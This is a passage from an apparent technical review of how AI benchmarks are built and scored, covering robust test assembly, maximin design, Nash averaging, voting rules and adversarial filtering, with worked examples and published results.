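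Simulation can also overstate how accurately a small panel estimates discrimination. The panel's estimates vary more than the true values because they include sampling error. In the table's example with 20 models, the estimates correlate at about 0.56 with the true values, but a simulation that treats those estimates as true would give a correlation of about 0.77. Shrinking the estimates with a prior before simulating reduces this error. The simulated models are also unrelated unless the builder gives them shared response patterns.

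Simulation tests whether the software can recover known parameters, while splitting the real models into halves tests whether the estimates are stable. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses both checks on language models that mark students' answers, with ten random splits. A builder should use both, and make at least some of the splits by model family.

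### Allowing for error when choosing items

Robust test assembly uses a cautious estimate of each item's information. Veldkamp and colleagues draw many plausible sets of parameters for each item, calculate the item's information under each set, and use a value about one standard deviation below the middle of the results. Software then selects the test items as usual, using these lower values.

Suppose item P has an estimated discrimination of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8, and item Q has 1.6 with a standard error of 0.2. With these estimates, peak information is 1.00 for P and 0.64 for Q. If the builder first subtracts one standard error from each discrimination, peak information is 0.36 for P and 0.49 for Q, so the builder would choose Q.

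The method may change a test's stated information more than it changes which items are selected. Veldkamp and colleagues built 20-item tests from 253 number-series questions, which they had calibrated with 3,000 people who each answered 20 questions. Allowing for error in discrimination lowered the tests' stated information by 20% to 37%, but 80% to 95% of the selected items stayed the same. For the admission test, which had 41,500 candidates, the stated information fell by 5% and the selection didn't change.

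AI panels are much smaller, so the correction could matter more, but subtracting one standard deviation from every item is only a compromise. Veldkamp and colleagues warn that it may be too cautious for long tests and recommend it when the test uses less than about 16% of the pool. It also requires accurate standard errors. If 1,000 related models provide only as much information as 95 unrelated ones, treating them as independent makes the standard errors, and therefore the safety margin, about a third of the correct size.

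## Worst-case selection: maximin test design and Nash averaging

Maximin test design and Nash averaging both select items with the worst case in mind, but they define the worst case differently. In maximin test design, which comes from educational testing, the worst case is the ability level that the test measures least precisely. In Nash averaging, which comes from AI research, it is the mix of tasks on which the systems being tested do worst. A question that nobody can answer is therefore useless in maximin test design, but Nash averaging may give it all the weight.

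### Raising the lowest point of the information curve

A builder who sets a target information curve has to decide how much information the test needs at each ability, but may not know how much the pool can supply. To avoid this problem, van der Linden and Boekkooi-Timminga (1989), in *A Maximin Model for Test Design with Practical Constraints*, had the builder specify only the relative shape of the curve. A computer then finds the *n* items that make the curve as high as possible:

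maximise *y*, subject to

- Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(θₖ)*xᵢ* ≥ *rₖy* at every chosen ability level θₖ
- Σᵢ *xᵢ* = *n*
- *xᵢ* = 0 or 1 for every item *i* in the pool

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if item *i* goes into the test and 0 if not, and *Iᵢ*(θₖ) is the item's information at ability level θₖ. The builder uses *rₖ* to set how much information each level should have relative to the others. The computer solves for *y* and all the *xᵢ*. If every *rₖ* is 1, *y* can't exceed the information at the worst-measured level, so maximising *y* makes that minimum as large as possible.

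Suppose a pool has plenty of items like X and Y from the section on item response theory. X is very informative at θ = 0, and Y is moderately informative at θ = 2. The table shows which 20 items a builder would choose under different rules.

| Rule | Items chosen | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 2 | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total information | 20 X | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0.22 and 0.84 |
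| Maximin, *r* = 1 and 1 | 3 X, 17 Y | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.46 and 0.47 |
| Maximin, *r* = 4 and 1 | 11 X, 9 Y | 11.9 | 3.0 | 0.29 and 0.57 |
| Maximin, *r* = 1 and 1, at least 8 X | 8 X, 12 Y | 9.3 | 3.6 | 0.33 and 0.53 |

Choosing items by their total information at both levels selects X every time and leaves strong models badly measured. The maximin rule selects mostly items like Y, because each adds little information and the test needs many of them. Setting *r* to 4 and 1 makes the standard error at θ = 0 about half that at θ = 2.

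The last row adds a content constraint. If the items like X were the only algebra questions and the test needed at least eight of them, the builder would require the *xᵢ* of those items to add up to at least 8. This requirement lowers the minimum information from 4.5 to 3.6. Other constraints can be added the same way. For example, *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* ≤ 1 prevents the test from including both of two near-identical questions.

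The method protects only the ability levels the builder lists, so information can still drop between them, as in Verstralen and Verhelst's four-item test. It also treats the estimated item parameters as correct.

### Minimax designs for estimating item parameters

A related method selects test-takers for estimating those parameters, since some provide more information about an item than others. In the two-parameter model, the D-optimal design, which minimises the joint uncertainty about an item's difficulty and discrimination, uses two equal groups of test-takers, one with an 18% chance of solving the item and one with an 82% chance.

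To find these people, the tester must already know the item's parameters. If the discrimination is 1 and the tester guesses a difficulty of 0, the tester will choose groups with abilities of about −1.5 and 1.5. If the difficulty is really 3, these groups will answer correctly 1% and 19% of the time, and the first group's answers will provide almost no information about the parameters.

One solution is to work in steps, re-estimating the parameters after each batch of answers and using the new estimates to choose the next test-takers. Berger, King and Wong (2000), in *Minimax D-Optimal Designs for Item Response Theory Models*, instead proposed choosing in advance the mix of abilities that does best under the least favourable parameter values. They found that this can be nearly as efficient as working in steps. It would suit someone building an AI evaluation who has to commit to a panel before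 seeing any results, but they can only choose among models that exist, and there may be no model with an 82% chance of solving a very hard item.

### Choosing tasks against the agents

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging as a way to score AI systems, which they call agents, on a collection of tasks. It keeps every task in the collection but gives each a weight, and a weight of zero amounts to leaving the task out. Here is an invented example with scores between 0 and 1:

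| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

The weights come from an imaginary game in which one player chooses a mix of agents to get a high score and the other chooses a mix of tasks to keep that score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix.

In this example, the task player gives task 3 no weight, because both agents do very well on it. If task 1 has weight *w* and task 2 has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 0.5 + 0.4*w* and B scores 0.7 − 0.1*w*. The agent player will pick the agent with the higher score, so the task player chooses *w* to make that score as low as possible. This happens when the scores are equal, at *w* = 0.4. The weights are therefore 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and both agents score 0.66. The task player can't do better, because a mix of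 20% A and 80% B scores 0.66 on both task 1 and task 2.

In the paper's version, each player chooses a mix of agents and a mix of tasks, but the resulting weights are the same. An agent's Nash average is its score averaged over the tasks with the equilibrium weights.

### What happens when a task is copied

Suppose someone adds an exact copy of task 2. The plain averages become 0.71 for A and 0.74 for B, so B overtakes A even though the copy adds no information about either agent. Under Nash averaging, the two copies share the weight of 0.6 and both agents still score 0.66.

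In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a minor variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. The agents' Nash averages are 85.1, 85.0 and 85.1 with or without the variant.

This property, called invariance to copies or clone invariance, would let a builder include every available task without worrying about duplicates. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Deviation Ratings* that it prevents manipulation on public sites where anyone can submit prompts. Without it, a model's supporters could raise the model's score by submitting many versions of a prompt it handles well.

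The invariance can fail when a game has several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. They prove that copying a task changes the equilibria only by letting the copies share its weight. But copying can change which equilibrium has the most entropy.

The invented response matrix in the opening section shows this once the builder removes item 8, which no model solves. At equilibrium, items 3, 4 and 7 share half the weight and items 5 and 6 share the other half. Models A and B each score 1/2. With the weight spread evenly within each group, C scores 1/3 and D scores 1/4. If the builder also deletes item 4, which has the same results as item 3, C falls to 1/4 and ties with D, while A and B stay at 1/2. Copies of an item can therefore still affect the ranking of weaker models, though not the scores of the top models.

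### A broken task can take all the weight

If a fourth task is added to the first example, with a faulty answer key that gives every agent 0, the task player puts all the weight on it, because no other choice makes the scores as low. Both agents then have a Nash average of 0, and the three working tasks don't affect the result. In maximin test design, by contrast, an item that nobody can solve provides no information at any ability, so adding it never raises *y*.

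A task can therefore be hard without separating agents, and Nash averaging favors hard tasks. A theorem in the paper shows that if every score equals the agent's skill minus the task's difficulty, the hardest task gets all the weight, even though all tasks separate the agents by the same amounts.

The usual remedy is to rescale each task separately, so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. This means dividing zero by zero on the broken task and on task 3, where both agents score 0.95, so the builder has to drop both. The two remaining tasks get weights of 0.5 each instead of 0.4 and 0.6.

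Rescaling doesn't help if the broken task produces even a tiny difference. Suppose a weak agent C joins the other two and gets 0.01 on the broken task by luck:

| | Task 1, raw and rescaled | Task 2, raw and rescaled | Broken task, raw and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Agent B | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Agent C | 0.3 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 | 0.01 → 1 |

The equilibrium weights are now 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7, and all three agents score 3/7. C is worst on both working tasks but ties for first because of one hundredth of a point on the broken one. Classical item analysis would have flagged the broken task for negative discrimination, since only the weakest agent scores on it.

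### The Atari result

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published scores for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games. The agents included learning programs, a human player and a baseline that acted at random. After rescaling, the human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than humans because the suite contained too many games that suited programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

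The tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Agents with positive weight at equilibrium always have equal scores, so a human who does best on a few games that the programs play badly can tie for first without matching them elsewhere. The researchers also used whichever equilibrium their software found, which may not be the one with maximum entropy. Finally, the result applies only to the programs of that time. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard suite.

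Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that Nash averaging's weights depend on which agents are in the data, and that users may have good reasons to prefer other weights. They call the method "a harsh master" because it takes an adversarial view.

### Adversarial task selection

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object that Nash averaging can rank agents on very few tasks, a problem they call adversarial task selection. They ran it on eight agents and 54 Atari games. With raw scores, it put all the weight on a skiing game in which every agent scored below −10,000. After rescaling, it put all the weight on four games: Assault (0.36), Boxing (0.29), Breakout (0.26) and Venture (0.09), and four agents tied for first.

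When Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player, the weight moved to Montezuma's Revenge (0.40), Breakout (0.39), Gopher (0.17) and Asterix (0.03). Of these games, only Breakout had weight before the change. The human replaced one of the four programs that had tied for first.

They found the same problem in AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, such as using databases and browsing websites. Web shopping got 86.5% of the weight and household tasks got the rest. GPT-4 came first on every task except web shopping, but under this weighting it tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

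Such small sets are to be expected. Unless scores coincide, the number of tasks with positive weight at equilibrium equals the number of agents that tie for first. Both numbers were four in each Atari analysis and two in AgentBench. The number of weighted tasks therefore cannot exceed the number of agents, so a comparison of 20 models on 10,000 tasks would use at most 20 of the tasks. Errors in the scores on those few tasks could easily change the ranking.

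Lanctot and colleagues also reject invariance to copied tasks as a goal, because it prevents evaluators from giving important tasks more weight by repeating them. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, arguing that a site where anyone can submit prompts needs protection from redundant prompts as well as redundant models. Each position makes sense for some suites. An estimate of usefulness should count the repetition if a task appears often because people often need it done, but not if it appears often because someone copied it.

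### Treating tasks as voters

Voting-as-Evaluation, the alternative from Lanctot and colleagues, treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by their scores, and a voting rule combines the rankings. The method doesn't compare scores across tasks, so they don't need rescaling. A broken task on which every agent scores 0 ranks all agents equally and has no effect. In the example with agent C, the lucky 0.01 becomes one vote for C, but C still loses to A and to B by two tasks to one.

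They favour a rule called maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, it counts the tasks on which the first beats the second and subtracts those on which it loses. It then finds probabilities for choosing an agent such that no rival choice would win on average. An agent that beats every other agent one-on-one (a Condorcet winner) gets a probability of 1. If three agents beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each gets 1/3. This is still a worst-case calculation, but the opponent picks rival agents instead of tasks, so every task still counts.

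Maximal lotteries have three useful properties:

- A Condorcet winner always comes first.
- Adding a copy of an agent doesn't affect the other agents.
- If two groups of tasks favour the same choice, the combined group does too.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) notes that voting rules without probabilities can't have the last of the three together with either of the others.

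All nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried on the Atari data ranked a program called Rainbow first. Adding the human and the random player barely changed the order of the original eight programs. GPT-4 came first on AgentBench under every rule. These rankings are clearly more stable than those from Nash averaging, though stability alone doesn't make them right.

Lanctot and colleagues used voting rules and Elo, the chess rating system, to predict the order of finish in 3,000 human games of the board game Diplomacy from about 28,000 others. Some voting rules predicted the order better than Elo, and one did worse. They did not test the maximal lotteries rule.

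Voting also ignores the size of a win, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.4. The result also depends on which tasks are included. In the first example, A and B are tied, but adding a copy of task 2 gives B two votes to one.

### When the mix of voters changes

Maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to such changes. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with three models and two groups of human voters. English speakers prefer model 1 to the others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Within each group, every preference is held by 80% to 20%. If 51% of the voters are English speakers, the lottery gives model 1 a probability of 100%. If 49% are, models 1 and 3 each get just under 50%.

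Khalaf and colleagues therefore maximise the win rate in the least favourable group. In this example, their robust lottery chooses model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time, and wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group. Model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. They also used real votes from LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, and split them into four groups by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided the probability among four models.

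Another option is to keep the groups separate. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a set of winners for each context, such as a prompt or a group of users. This helps someone choose a model for a known purpose, but it doesn't produce a single ranking.

### Rewarding tasks that separate models

Liu and colleagues kept the game between models and tasks but changed the task player's objective. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a prompt and gains when one model's answer is much better than the other's. The third player gains nothing from a prompt that every model fails equally, so its objective is closer to discrimination than to difficulty.

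Choosing prompts by equilibrium ratings also differs from choosing those that best separate models on average. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues repeatedly drew 64 random prompts and added the one that best separated the average pair of models. New models that maximised their Elo ratings came to specialise in a few skills, and so did the prompts. When the researchers used equilibrium ratings to choose both prompts and models, the skills remained varied, because a prompt had to separate the models that mattered at equilibrium. A builder who selects prompts only by how well they separate models on average risks narrowing the suite to a few skills in the same way.

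However, games with three players are harder to solve and can have many unrelated equilibria. Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy no longer protects against copies, so Liu and colleagues developed a measure of entropy that counts similar options as one. Marris and colleagues calculate ratings that are the same for all the equilibria their method allows, so they don't have to choose one.

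Liu and colleagues tested their method on 17 models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed in first place even after they added 500 redundant prompts chosen to make it look bad. Its Elo rank had already fallen sharply with 250. The guarantee covers only exact copies, but the rankings changed gradually with near-copies. The test shows that the method resists this kind of manipulation, but Gemini's first place is weak evidence of its quality because the same model judged all the answers.

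### Equilibria without numerical scores

*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) combines the adversarial game with voting. Each player ranks their own options for every choice the opponent could make. These rankings act as votes, weighted by how often the opponent makes each choice, and a voting rule picks the best response. At a context-ordinal Nash equilibrium, each player uses only options that win their own vote.

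Gemp and colleagues replaced each of the eight Atari programs' scores with one of four grades, based on the quartile the program fell into on that game. With this grading, a game on which every program scores low doesn't give them all low grades. Rainbow came out strongest even though the other player chose the games adversarially, whereas ordinary Nash averaging had produced a four-way tie.

This suggests that the tie depended partly on the numerical scale, but the evidence comes from a single dataset with eight agents. The result may also depend on the grades and the voting rule. These equilibria are also harder to compute, because the game may no longer be zero-sum, even when the players' aims are opposed.

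### Choosing tasks during the evaluation

Nash averaging and the voting methods are usually applied to existing results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) studies how to rank agents from as few scores as possible. In each round, an algorithm chooses one task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. An algorithm does well if its ranking becomes accurate early and stays accurate.

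The researchers generated artificial scores for eight agents on 50 tasks. Each task's ranking of the agents was a random variation on one true ranking. They also simulated scores from published results for eight agents on 57 Atari games. The table shows the average error in identifying and ordering the top three agents over 10,000 rounds, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

| Method | Artificial, tasks mostly agree | Artificial, tasks disagree more | Atari |
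|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Maximal lotteries | 0.019 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.241 |

Soft Condorcet Optimization chooses ratings to contradict as few head-to-head results as possible. Nash averaging did worst on the artificial data and nearly worst on Atari, where the table gives the result for a version that updates continuously. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that Nash averaging concentrates on tasks whose rankings may be far from the true one. The rankings for 15 of the 57 Atari games each disagree with the overall ranking on at least eight of the 28 pairs of agents.

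The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nash averaging, because the correct answer was always a consensus across all tasks. For Atari, the researchers defined the correct ranking as the one that disagrees least with the rankings on individual games, which favours voting methods. Nash averaging is meant to show how agents perform under the least favourable mix of tasks, which the study didn't measure. But the results are good evidence against using Nash averaging to find the best agent overall.

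Most of the algorithms picked tasks at random. Proportional representation instead used a smaller set of tasks, chosen to proportionally reflect the different rankings in the full set. It had the lowest error when rankings varied more between tasks, but it did worse than Elo on Atari.

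## Adversarial filtering of an existing pool

Adversarial filtering permanently removes the items that a chosen model, the filter model, solves, whereas Nash averaging only reweights tasks. Its original purpose was to remove items that a model can solve without the skill the suite is meant to test. Builders now use it mostly to make saturated suites harder.

### Superficial cues

SNLI is a large set of sentence pairs from Stanford, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and if they often put "not" in the contradictions, a model can get many items right just by looking for that word. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained and tested the language model RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. It got 72% of the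 items right, when guessing would give about 33%.

Adversarial filtering began in 2018 with SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Its developers generated wrong options by machine and kept replacing the ones a model could detect. HellaSwag repeated this in 2019 with stronger filter models. The procedure needs a supply of machine-written options and a newly trained model in every round. Le Bras and colleagues also warn that models may learn to tell machine-written text from human text, which would be another superficial cue.

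### How AFLite works

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs no new options. It works on any existing pool of classification items:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small random part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a weak classifier on the representations in one part and have it predict the keys in the other. The classifier is usually linear, so it can only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.
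3. Repeat step 2 with many different random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were correct. If 40 of 48 classifiers predicted an item's key, its score is 0.83.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold such as 0.75.
6. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when a round finds fewer removable items than the fixed number, or when the pool has shrunk to a chosen size.

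The classifiers never predict items they trained on, so a high score means an item follows a pattern found in other items. Repeating the rounds also makes the remaining items harder. When Le Bras and colleagues used one model to remove the same number of items in a single pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what remained of SNLI, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

### The drop on SNLI

RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI, so filtering lowered its score by 30 points. The table shows how the result depends on which model supplies the representations. ESIM is an older and weaker network than BERT, which is weaker than RoBERTa.

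| Scored on SNLI | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (another version) | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Humans | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The models also trained on filtered data, which for the last column meant only 92,000 of the 550,000 training items. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% with a random training set of that size.

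There is good evidence that AFLite removes some superficial cues. Le Bras and colleagues added an artificial cue to 75% of a synthetic dataset, and AFLite removed most of the items that had it. They also tested RoBERTa on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words. On one type of pair, RoBERTa scored 46% when trained on filtered data, compared with 28% when trained on all of SNLI and 20% when trained on a random set the size of the filtered one.

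But the filter doesn't distinguish cues from skill, because RoBERTa's representations contain whatever the model has learned about the task. A linear classifier may predict an item's key because those representations capture the sentences' meaning. Human accuracy fell by ten points, which suggests that AFLite also removed many easy items, a possibility Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. Some cues also remained, since RoBERTa still scored 48.5% without the premise.

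### The filter model's handicap

A suite built from one model's failures is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 items, and 120 items defeat both. If the builder removes everything model A solves, 200 items remain. Model A scores 0% on them, and model B scores 40% because it solves 80 of them. If the builder removes only the items that both models solve, 280 remain, and each model scores 28.6%.

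The second rule is fair to A and B but not to other models. Suppose model C also solves 800 items and shares 120 failures with each of A and B, and that all three fail the same 90 items.

| Items kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those A fails | 200 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Those A or B fails | 280 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 46.4% |

When A is the filter model, any other model's score is the share of A's failures that it solves. A sister model that fails 180 of the same 200 items would score 10%. A weaker model that solves 700 items of the pool, including 90 of A's failures, would score 45% and overtake B.

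The SNLI results fit this pattern. RoBERTa led BERT by 1.3 points before filtering, 9.6 points after filtering with BERT, and 5.6 points after filtering with RoBERTa.

### Eighteen filter models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the handicap systematically. They used 18 language models both as filters and as the models to be scored. Their four datasets were SNLI and MNLI, which test inference between sentences, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

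They changed AFLite so that it filtered only the evaluation items. They trained the weak classifiers on the training data, used them to predict the labels of the evaluation items, and removed every item with a score of at least 0.75. They trained the models being evaluated separately from the weak classifiers, on unfiltered data. Each result is an average over three training runs and three filtering runs.

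In most cases the first round removed more than half of the evaluation items. Stronger filter models generally produced harder suites. On the full MNLI set most models scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Scores after filtering were about 35% to 45% on both inference sets, slightly above chance. On the commonsense sets most models stayed well above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that these sets were harder to begin with, so the weak classifiers found fewer items to remove.

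The ranking of the evaluated models changed depending on which model did the filtering. On the commonsense datasets, strong models still tended to rank above weak ones, but on the inference datasets, filtering with the strongest models scrambled the ranking.

Models did especially badly when they shared a base model with the filter model. None of these models rose compared with the unfiltered ranking, and nearly all fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall.

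Filtering also left items on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each evaluation item in MNLI and SNLI, and the original developers had accepted an item only if at least three agreed. On average, 88% of the labels matched the key in the full sets, compared with 73% after filtering with the strongest model. Agreement was about 90% among the items removed in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, though all filtering of this kind tends to raise the share of wrong keys. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict the distribution of people's answers.

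### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the unstable rankings. Each filter model may bias the suite against particular models, which would make filtered suites unreliable for comparing models. Or the remaining items may be so hard that the models are mostly guessing and small random differences decide their order.

Noise can explain much of the reshuffling on the inference sets. If 18 models are spread over ten percentage points, neighbours are on average 0.6 points apart. On a filtered suite of 2,000 items, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so neighbours would often swap ranks by chance.

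But noise can't explain why no model rose in the ranking when its own base model was the filter, because by chance a model in the middle would rise about as often as it fell. So at least this part of the effect is bias.

### TruthfulQA's two sets of questions

*TruthfulQA* allows a simple check on filtering, because only some of its questions were filtered. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. They tried these on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. The final suite contains both sets.

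Each answer gets a truth score from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues report average scores for the whole suite and for the unfiltered questions, so readers can calculate the averages for the filtered questions.

| Model | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (filter model) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 |
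| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The filter model and GPT-J score almost the same on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-J scores ten points higher on the filtered ones. The filtering therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between them on the full suite.

The filtering also affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models tend to be less truthful. On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 is no less truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter version. But the finding doesn't depend entirely on the filter. In the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family, which wasn't used for the filtering, the largest model also scores lowest on the unfiltered questions.

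The filter model's disadvantage nearly disappeared with a different prompt. Lin and colleagues had filtered with a prompt of ordinary trivia questions and answers. When they instead told GPT-3 to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, it scored 0.58 on the filtered questions and 0.60 on the others. The two sets aren't perfectly comparable, since Lin and colleagues had more experience when they wrote the second, but the other models' scores suggest they are about equally hard.

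### Filtering with several models

Phang and colleagues proposed filtering with a varied group of models to spread the handicap, but they didn't test the idea. Justin Li tested it in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), using stored results from two large suites.

Suppose a builder keeps an item when fewer than four of eight panel members solve it. If exactly three of the other seven solve an item, the builder keeps it if the eighth model fails it and drops it if that model solves it. On all other items, the eighth model's answer makes no difference. Its answers can therefore only add items that it fails and remove items that it solves. Li proves that, for any threshold and any pool, a model never scores higher on a suite it helped to select than it would have if an outside model had replaced it on the panel.

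This penalty shrinks as the panel grows. On BigCodeBench, a suite of programming tasks, it averaged 4.07 percentage points with random panels of eight models and 0.39 with panels of 96, roughly halving each time the panel doubled. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with eight models to 1.03 with 64.

The penalty partly carries over to other prompts. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats. When panels of eight models filtered the tasks using their results in one format, panel members lost 4.05 points in that format and 1.24 in the other. As with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the weaknesses that the filter picked up depended partly on the prompt.

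Filtering also puts models outside the panel at a disadvantage if they are related to models on it. Li compared eight-model panels that included four models from one line with panels that included only one. Other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower, relative to unrelated models of similar ability, on the suites produced with four of their relatives on the panel. The effect is small, but some leaderboards have smaller gaps between adjacent models.

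### A real panel of eight

MMLU-Pro's developers used this kind of filter. They removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and later reviewed what was left. Four of the eight were from Meta's Llama 2 line. Li found stored MMLU results for five of the eight and compared their scores on the original questions that MMLU-Pro kept with their scores on all of MMLU. Their scores dropped 1.68 points more on the kept questions than those of models with similar overall accuracy that were not used in the filtering. The largest extra drop was 5.4 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Yi-6B did about a point better than expected.

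These data also help distinguish bias from noise. Among the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones, 261 of the 2,775 pairs changed order on the kept questions. Random sets with the same number of questions per subject changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs. But most of the changes involved models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, seven of the 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random sets.

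Li then added 79 models descended from the filter models and found 36 reversals too large to attribute to chance. In every one, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. So both readings are right, since luck reorders the models that score close to guessing and bias lowers the ranking of those related to the filter models. Li can't separate the filter's effect from that of the developers' later review, and many of the models are several years old.

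Filtering tasks against a panel of models is less likely to disadvantage an able model that is unrelated to the panel. BigCodeBench-Hard has 148 of BigCodeBench's 1,140 tasks, and one condition for keeping a task was that fewer than half of a panel of models solved it. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 ranked in a different order on these tasks than on the full suite. Random sets of 148 tasks change the order of between 615 and 975 pairs, so this selection changed the ranking no more than random selection can.

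A panel can also select the items that its members handle well. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a suite of harmful medical requests in Japanese, kept requests that models from at least two of five families refused. Refusing is the correct response, so any bias should favour the five families. The paper reports no systematic bias, because only two of the five scored above three comparison models from other families. This is a weak test, because a family can benefit from the selection and still score below the comparison models if it is less safe to begin with.

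### Cues that a stronger model can still use

Filtering has also been tested on recent models for its original purpose, removing superficial cues. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options from each of 11,990 multiple-choice questions in an examination for Ukrainian judges, eight times in random order. Haiku picked the right option 38% of the time, and it was right all eight times on 1,419 questions. Random guessing would be expected to get all eight right on fewer than one question.

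Ovcharov dropped every item that Haiku got right at least five times, which left 8,128. The table shows how often models picked the right option on the remaining items, still without seeing the question. The last column subtracts the score a model would get just from favouring certain answer positions.

| Model | Correct without the question | Points above its habit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (filter model) | 20.4% | −4.3 |
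| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 0.5 |

GPT-5.6 can still answer half of the questions correctly without reading them, although the questions look clean when tested with Haiku. Haiku scores below chance because the filter kept questions on which Haiku prefers a wrong option. Llama's score is an accident of option order, since it chose the first option 92% of the time and that option was correct in 29% of the questions. Four models scored well above what their preferences for certain option positions would produce. The other models that took no part in the filtering all scored within about three points of that level.

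The questions were public before the strongest models finished training, so these models might have memorised the answers. Ovcharov tested this by hiding a wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at picking the right answer on those questions than on others. More likely, the models recognise which option sounds like real law. That skill is relevant for a judge, so answering without the question isn't always cheating, but it is different from applying the law to the question.

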